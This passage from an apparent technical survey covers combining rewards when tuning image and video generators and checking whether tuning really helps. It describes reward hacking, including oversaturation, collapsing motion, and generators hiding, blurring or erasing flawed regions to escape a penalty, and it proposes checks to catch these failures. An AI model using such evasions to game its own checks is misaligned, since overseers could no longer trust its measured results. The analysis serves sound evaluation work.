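However, aesthetics and prompt following don't conflict at every setting. *MIRO* (2025) describes a generator whose reward weights can be changed at inference. Selecting its images by aesthetic score could lower the GenEval result. But among the aesthetics weights tested, 0.625 gave the highest GenEval result, so a moderate preference for attractive images seems compatible with following the prompt.

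### Training on images that no other image beats

Some methods compare images by dominance, which avoids having to decide how much of one aspect is worth giving up for another. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. Images A, B and C from the earlier example don't dominate one another. An image D with 0.55 on aesthetics and 0.70 on faithfulness scores lower than B on both, so B dominates it. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto set, here A, B and C.

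Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot*, use this set in reinforcement learning. They combine four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, faithfulness (measured by CLIP) and sentiment, which is how positive an emotion the image evokes. Each training step works as follows:

1. A language model expands the user's prompt with extra detail.
2. The method puts a marker for one of the four rewards in front of the expanded prompt.
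3. The generator produces a batch of images, and the reward models score each image on all four aspects.
4. The method finds the Pareto set and gives every other image a reward of zero.
5. The update makes the images in the Pareto set more likely, in proportion to their score on the marked aspect.

The method repeats this for all four markers and adds up the updates. It doesn't rescale the scores, so an aspect with generally higher scores still has more influence.

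In batches of 256, about 20% to 30% of the images were in the Pareto set. The expected share would be about 17% if the four scores were unrelated, so the higher figure fits a mild conflict between the aspects. The filter becomes weaker as developers add aspects, because more images are then unbeaten on at least one. It can also keep images that do well on only one aspect. The most beautiful image in a batch stays in the set even if it doesn't match the prompt, unless an equally beautiful image is at least as good on every other aspect and better on at least one.

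Lee and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated 32 images for each of 1,632 prompts. For the weighted-sum baseline, they used DPOK, an earlier reinforcement-learning method, and weighted the scores equally.

| Method | Faithfulness | Aesthetics | Human preference | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| DPOK, weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
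| Parrot, tuning only the generator | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
| Parrot, full system | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 |

Tuning only the generator improved all four aspect scores. This is the best evidence for the method, although the DPOK baseline is easy to beat because it hardly changed the generator. The four scores are also the training rewards, so they aren't independent evidence that the images got better.

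In the full system, which also tunes the language model that expands the prompts, the other scores rose but faithfulness to the user's original prompt fell by 28%. Lee and colleagues had anticipated that the extra detail might crowd out the main subject, so they steer the image towards both the original and the expanded prompt during sampling. This raised faithfulness only from 0.162 to 0.167.

The full system did better in human evaluation. For each of 100 prompts, 20 raters chose the best of five images from different models, and Parrot did best on every question, including which image matched the original prompt. CLIP may give lower scores for added detail that people don't mind. Raters may also have judged the more attractive images to be better matches because of a halo effect.

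*POCA* applies the Pareto set to a narrower task, the rendering of text in images, because weighted sums often made training unstable there.

### Keeping only pairs with an undisputed winner

Dominance is easier to apply to preference pairs. In ordinary DPO with VisionReward, the winner is the output with the higher weighted sum of checklist answers. Xu and colleagues found that in 28% of the video pairs selected this way, the loser was better on at least one aspect. Training on such a pair teaches the generator to do worse on that aspect.

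Their alternative, multi-dimensional preference optimization (MPO), keeps a pair only if the winner is at least as good on every aspect, so a gain on one aspect can no longer make up for a loss on another. MPO would discard the pair of A and B but keep the pair of B and D. For images from Stable Diffusion XL, 760,000 of about 1.77 million possible pairs passed. MPO still uses the learned weights within each aspect and in the total score, where it requires a minimum gap between the two images.

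Xu and colleagues tuned the video generator CogVideoX-5B on about 5,000 pairs selected by each rule. VisionReward rates videos on nine aspects, and these are its scores for four of them, together with the total:

| Method | Faithfulness | Visual quality | Motion | Physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.344 | 4.303 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by total | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.356 | 4.515 |
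| DPO with MPO | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.356 | 4.573 |

Ordinary DPO lowered faithfulness, while MPO raised it. Both methods improved some other aspects but reduced motion, by 36% with ordinary DPO and 21% with MPO, even though no winner in the MPO pairs had a lower motion score than the loser. A likely reason is that VisionReward's yes/no answers are coarse. Two clips that differ slightly in motion can get the same answers and tie on motion, and the stiller clip can then win on stability.

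VisionReward selected the pairs and also graded the results, so the table may overstate the gains. The VBench benchmark gives some independent support. After training with MPO, the smaller CogVideoX-2B improved from 68.4 to 71.5 on showing several requested objects and from 55.6 to 57.6 on showing the requested scene. The VBench test didn't include a model trained with ordinary DPO on VisionReward's totals, so it doesn't show how much the dominance rule contributed.

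A stricter rule didn't help. When Xu and colleagues required the winner to be at least as good as the loser on every question, the total score was 4.514, about the same as with ordinary DPO. To find enough pairs under this rule, they had to accept smaller gaps in total score, so the winners were less clearly better.

No rule for combining aspect scores can correct a wrong one. VisionReward's model often misjudges hands, so a pair can pass the test even though the winner has the worse hand. *Strong Reward Only* makes the more general point that using more rewards doesn't in itself prevent reward hacking, and that the benefit depends on how reliable each reward is.

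### Criteria that fit the prompt

UnifiedReward-Flex compares two still images on three standard aspects, faithfulness, visual quality and aesthetics, and adds others if the prompt calls for them. The detailed criteria within each standard aspect also depend on the prompt. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded mythical beast, the model added an aspect for narrative and interaction, to check whether the picture shows the healing and not just two figures side by side.

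The reward model names a winner on each aspect and an overall winner, rather than giving scores that could be added up. During tuning, the generator produces nine images per prompt, and the reward model compares every pair. If an image beats six of the other eight on faithfulness, four on quality and two on aesthetics, its win rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which average 0.5. Win rates largely avoid the problem of unequal scales, because a clear ranking of nine images always produces the same set of win rates. For the same reason, they don't show how much better one image is than another.

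Added aspects differ from prompt to prompt and sometimes from pair to pair, so they count only through the overall winner. The final advantage combines both parts:

advantage = 0.7 · advantage from the average win rate + 0.3 · advantage from the overall win rate

FLUX.1-dev improved on both sides of the main conflict, with its aesthetic score rising from 6.13 to 6.56 and its GenEval score from 62.18 to 69.62. The video generator Wan2.1 improved on all seven of VBench's quality measures. Other rewards often reduce motion in video, but Wan2.1's dynamic degree rose from 58.6 to 70.8, whereas tuning on VideoReward lowered it to 41.6.

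The flexible criteria probably account for only a small part of these gains. UnifiedReward-Think, an earlier model with a fixed checklist, had already raised the aesthetic score to 6.53 and GenEval to 68.20. It trailed UnifiedReward-Flex by more on UniGenBench (68.89 compared with 73.95), but the training prompts came from the same benchmark family. When Wang and colleagues left out the overall win rate, and with it all the added aspects, the UniGenBench score fell only to 73.44 and the T2I-CompBench score rose slightly. Some flexibility remained in this test, because the detailed criteria within the three standard aspects still depended on the prompt. The results suggest that an explicit comparison on faithfulness, by a model that can check it, matters more than a changing list of aspects.

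### Who sets the weights

Developers often set the weights themselves. In *JoyAI-Image*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use Flow-GRPO to tune an image model from the Chinese company JD on an aesthetic reward and a reward for matching the prompt. They report that the combination improves both qualities, but their account of this stage gives neither the weights nor a comparison with a single reward, so readers can't tell how the two were traded off.

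Song and colleagues are more open about how they choose images for an earlier round of fine-tuning. Annotators give each candidate a 5, 4, 3 or 0 ("eliminated") for aesthetics (50% of the total), information density (30%) and purity of style (20%). One example of a 0 for density is a single object on a plain background. This suits a model meant to draw rich scenes, but the training data will contain few of the sparse pictures that some people like. Song and colleagues also noticed that annotators undervalued traditional forms such as Chinese ink painting, so they retrained the annotators.

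Weights can also be fitted to annotators' choices, as VisionReward does with regression. The weights then reflect the annotators' average preference instead of the developer's, but tuning a generator on the resulting reward exaggerates that average. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer image A and 30% prefer image B. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.85 higher, which represents the split correctly, but a generator trained to maximize that reward will favor images like A almost every time.

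*Position* (2025) argues that tuning for a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. It reports that reward models gave low scores to images that correctly followed prompts for unconventional aesthetics, and that generators produced conventionally beautiful images despite such prompts. Historically important artworks scored far below AI-generated images.

Letting users set the weights avoids imposing one compromise on everyone. MIRO takes these weights as a setting, and *POET* offers one prompt rewriter for faithfulness and another for visual appeal. In Parrot, users can choose which reward markers to put before the prompt. Using only the faithfulness marker gave more faithful images, and using only the aesthetics marker gave more attractive ones. UnifiedReward-Flex, which Wang and colleagues call "personalized", offers no such choice. It adapts to the prompt rather than the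 user, so it applies the same standards to everyone who enters the same prompt.

Even full control over the weights has limited value for someone with unusual taste. This user can decide how much aesthetics counts, but the aesthetics score still reflects what other people found beautiful. Lowering its weight makes the generator favor other people's taste less, but doesn't move its output towards the user's taste. That would require an aesthetics score learned from the user's ratings.

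## Checking that the tuned generator has improved

Tuning can raise the combined score through reward hacking no matter how a developer combines the aspect scores, so any check needs evidence from outside the training reward.

### Artifacts under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned copies of the same generator on different rewards to see how each reward fails. The generator was Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it. They trained one copy on HPSv2, one on the object detector Grounding DINO, one on a vision-language model fine-tuned to check images against their prompts, and one on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

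Each copy improved mainly on its own reward and on similar measures. Tuning on HPSv2 produced oversaturated colors and lowered the scores for objects and composition, and the run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Tuning on the detector or the prompt checker produced plainer scenes that contained the requested objects, but the aesthetic scores fell. Combining two rewards reduced these effects but did not remove them.

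All four cases showed artifacts, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair have the same prompt, but only one contains an artifact. The table shows how often each model gave the artifact-free image the higher score. The last column counts ties as half.

| Reward model | Right | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
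|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt checker | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 does little better than chance. Grounding DINO gives both images the same score 71% of the time, because a bent racket, for example, is still recognizable as a racket. In GRPO, rollouts with equal rewards have no advantage over one another, so training does not push the generator to remove the artifact.

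ArtifactReward, the last model in the table, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". Hong and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and tune only the wording of the question, using about 200 labeled images. In each round, a language model reviews the images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudges under the current wording and proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps those that best predict the labels. If the 202 test pairs overlap with these labeled images, the 80% accuracy is too optimistic.

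Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. GPT-4o graded the outputs on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. Arrows show the change from adding ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
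| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| Prompt checker | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |

Realism improved in every case. Aesthetics fell only where HPSv2 was part of the reward, which fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that ArtifactReward discourages exaggerated color.

Even without ArtifactReward, every reward in the table improved all three grades over the original model, which complicates the claim of reward hacking. These results come from the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, which had low grades to begin with. In the 7-billion-parameter version, HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. A stronger generator is probably easier to make worse. People also need to confirm the grades, since GPT-4o agreed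 poorly with human raters in the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues.

### Videos that stop moving

A video generator can often raise its reward by producing less motion. In *CoRe* (2026), 1,000 steps of tuning against a fixed reward model raised the reward from 0.636 to 0.742, while the dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated clips higher than real ones (0.753 compared with 0.554). Developers can easily monitor this comparison as a warning sign.

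*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which fine-tuning cut motion by 61% while the match between video and text improved. In tests with manipulated motion, the reward's motion-quality score agreed with the human majority only 23% of the time, so it was usually higher for the clip that most people liked less.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, tried to make the reward itself harder to exploit. Their annotators give each clip a pass or a fail on deformity, physical plausibility and match with the prompt. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss then trains the reward model to score passing clips above failing ones, but it doesn't limit the gaps between passing clips. One of them may get an extreme score because of some superficial feature, and the generator will learn to produce that feature. Lian and colleagues therefore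 add pairs of two passing clips and treat them as ties. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss is

loss = −½ · log σ(d) − ½ · log σ(−d)

It is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. Two failing clips don't count as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

The next table shows the effect of tuning HunyuanVideo with reward models trained on different pairs. Human fidelity is a benchmark score for anatomy, clothes and identity, and the motion-quality score comes from VideoAlign.

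| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | None | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| The same, plus all ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| The same, plus ties between passing clips only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

The three reward models are almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but tuning with them produces clearly different generators. This accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will affect the generator during tuning.

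The results are weaker evidence that the ties prevent reward hacking. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so shrinking all the gaps between rewards equally would change nothing, and any benefit must come from removing outliers. Most of the gain in human fidelity over ordinary pairs came from keeping people's identity consistent (0.786 to 0.860), while anatomy barely changed (0.915 to 0.916). Identity is easier to keep consistent when a person moves less, so ruling out another collapse requires measuring motion.

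### Ways to evade a regional reward

If a reward penalizes deformed hands, a generator can't increase the reward by oversaturating colors, but it might by hiding the hands. It could put them in pockets, crop them out, or draw them so small that the detector misses them.

The tuned generator could also blur hands. Patch-level Flow-GRPO reduces its penalty when ARGUS has low confidence, so if one rollout has a sharp but deformed hand and another has a smeared one, the smeared hand may escape the penalty and get the higher advantage. Rollouts share their early steps, so they are unlikely to differ in whether a hand is visible, but they can still differ in how sharp it is. RAHF should be less vulnerable to this, since RichHF-18K's annotators marked excessive blur as an artifact.

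Focus-N-Fix has a different loophole. It penalizes changes outside the mask, so the model can erase garbled lettering inside the mask instead of correcting it. Faithfulness rose slightly in its human study, which suggests that the model usually didn't erase the lettering.

A test can count such evasions as failures. The Achilles-Benchmark score does so under the definition in Li and colleagues' appendix, which is the one described earlier. The formula in their main text, taken literally, subtracts only defective images. In the earlier example, with 40 missing subjects and 270 defects among 800 outputs, that formula would give 66.25 instead of 61.25 because it counts the 40 evasions as successes. Li and colleagues don't report how many outputs failed the visibility check before and after tuning. Those counts would show whether the generator had learned to hide its subjects.

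A stricter test would require each hand to be visible, large and sharp enough to judge, and correctly drawn. Suppose the generator is given 100 prompts. Before tuning, 95 outputs have hands that can be judged, and 45 of those are correct. After tuning, only 60 can be judged, and 48 of those are correct. The success rate rises from 47% to 80% among outputs that can be judged, but only from 45% to 48% across all prompts.

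### Six checks

Each of these checks catches a failure that the training reward can miss:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| A judge not used in training | Gains that exist only on the training reward |
| Prompts from another source | Improvements limited to familiar prompts |
| Comparison with the original image outside its flawed regions | Damage to parts that were already good |
| Ratings of aspects that were not trained | Lost beauty, faithfulness or motion |
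| Several outputs for each prompt | Loss of variety |
| Blind human comparison | Mistakes that automatic judges share |

**An independent judge** is useful only if it can detect the flaw. Suppose a tuned generator produces the less flawed image in 80% of pairs. A judge that is right 53% of the time, like HPSv2 in Hong and colleagues' test, would give a win rate of 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.47, or 52%. A judge with 80% accuracy would give 68%. Li and colleagues found a clear improvement with each of their judges, which were HumanRefiner, GPT-4.1 and human raters.

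The judge should also score the generator at several points during training. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) found that a video generator tuned on VideoAlign improved at first and then declined, while one tuned on PickScore soon fell far below the original model. If a developer uses these scores to decide when to stop training, the final test needs new prompts, because the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck.

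**New prompts** should include some on which the original model succeeded. In the human study by Xing and colleagues, the original model had failed on all of them. With such prompts, generating another image with the original model from different noise would show how much improvement to expect from luck.

**Change outside the flawed regions** matters for methods meant to make local repairs. Xing and colleagues compared images from the original and tuned models using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when images are more alike. After tuning to reduce artifacts, the ratio was 21.6 for Focus-N-Fix and 15.4 for DRaFT. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, these correspond to typical changes of about 0.08 and 0.17.

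But these measures cover the whole image, so they count the repair as a change. If a hand covers 5% of the image and its pixels change by 0.3, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is about 0.07, even if nothing else changes. A better measure would use the same starting noise for both models, mask the flaws in the original image, and compare only the rest.

**Untrained aspects** need to be checked on each prompt, since averages can hide damage on individual prompts. Xing and colleagues therefore also took the lower of the artifact and faithfulness ratings for each prompt. After tuning for safety, these lower ratings averaged −0.085 for Focus-N-Fix and −0.295 for DRaFT, where 0 means no change. This measure helps compare methods, but a negative value doesn't prove harm, because the lower of two noisy ratings tends to be negative even when nothing has changed.

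Raters cannot judge **diversity** from only one image per model. A generator that drew the same excellent portrait from every starting noise could win every comparison. A developer can measure diversity by generating perhaps ten images per prompt with each model and comparing how much each model's images differ from one another on average. Hong and colleagues saw less variety after training on the detector or the prompt checker, and *CoRe* found that generated clips clustered in a narrow, high-reward region.

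### How many human comparisons are enough

In their human study of 300 image pairs, Li and colleagues hid which model had made each image and randomized the left and right positions. Patch-level Flow-GRPO scored 82.5%. For a win rate p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.825 and n = 300, it is 4.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 78% to 87%.

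Three raters per pair produced 900 judgments, but using n = 900 would wrongly shrink the margin to 2.5 points. People who look at the same two images tend to give the same answer, and here their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. If that figure is treated as the correlation between raters, the 900 judgments are worth about

900 / (1 + 2 × 0.78) ≈ 352

independent ones, which gives a margin of 4.0 points. Extra raters make the verdict on each pair more reliable, but additional prompts do much more to reduce the sampling error. The same applies to Xing and colleagues' study, which had 11 raters for each of 100 prompts. Its finding that artifacts improved for 56% of prompts has a margin of almost 10 points.

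The number of pairs behind the published 82.5% is somewhat uncertain, because 82.5% of 300 is 247.5 wins. Either ties entered the calculation or the number of pairs wasn't 300. If Li and colleagues excluded ties and had, say, 240 decided pairs, the margin would be 4.8 points. If they divided the 300 pairs among six tuned models, each would have only 50 pairs and the margin would be 10.5 points, which would still leave the result far above 50%.

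Smaller differences are less certain. Masked inpainting scored 62.5% and the adapted LocalDPO 58.3%, but the margin of error for the difference between two such results is about 8 points, even with 300 pairs each. A study needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

A larger sample doesn't make up for a narrow question, such as the one about plausibility alone in the Muse comparison.

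### When the generator is newer than its predictor

A predictor trained on RichHF-18K's old Stable Diffusion images may miss the subtler flaws of later generators, and it can become less useful even if the kinds of flaws stay the same. Suppose it flags 80% of flawed images and 20% of sound ones:

| Share of images with flaws | Share of flagged images that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 93%, as in the RichHF-18K test set | 98% |
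| 37%, as MagicMirror found for FLUX.1-dev | 70% |
| 10% | 31% |

As a generator improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the predictor's flags. This can also happen within a single tuning run, so a predictor that was adequate at the start may be misleading by the end.

Direct evidence for RichHF-18K is limited. Liang and colleagues tried RAHF on Muse, which is also an early generator. Results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggest that some of what ImageDoctor learned still applies to this newer model, but they don't show how many of the model's flaws ImageDoctor detects.

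For video, Lian and colleagues tested several predictors on clips from Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0, and from their company's collection. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Predictor | Deformity and physics, company clips | Deformity and physics, other generators | Match with prompt, company clips | Match with prompt, other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 62.3 | 67.1 | 52.8 | 54.1 |
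| VideoAlign | 54.4 | 71.6 | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| SoliReward | 78.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 60.3 |

SoliReward, trained on the company's clips, remained accurate on deformity and physics when tested on other generators, but lost 19 points on matching the prompt. A predictor can therefore fail on one aspect while still working on another. VideoScore, trained on older clips, kept some ability to judge structure. The older models may have scored low on matching the prompt for another reason. Lian and colleagues often pair clips from different prompts for training. If they also did this for the test, it penalizes predictors whose scores are comparable only within one prompt.

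Changing the annotators can affect evaluation results as much as changing the generator. When two trained annotators disagreed about an image in Achilles-600K, an expert settled it, so ARGUS learned a single answer for that image. A single answer makes sense for a sixth finger, but it hides real uncertainty about a stylized or partly hidden hand. Groups as small as Achilles-600K's 20 annotators or RichHF-18K's 27 may also have standards that other viewers don't share.

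Before reusing a predictor, a developer can have at least two new people label a few hundred images from the current generator, then compare how often the predictor agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. If two people agree on 85% of the images and the predictor agrees with each of them on 83%, it is probably still usable. If it agrees with them on only 65%, it needs new training data before it can serve as a reward or a judge.
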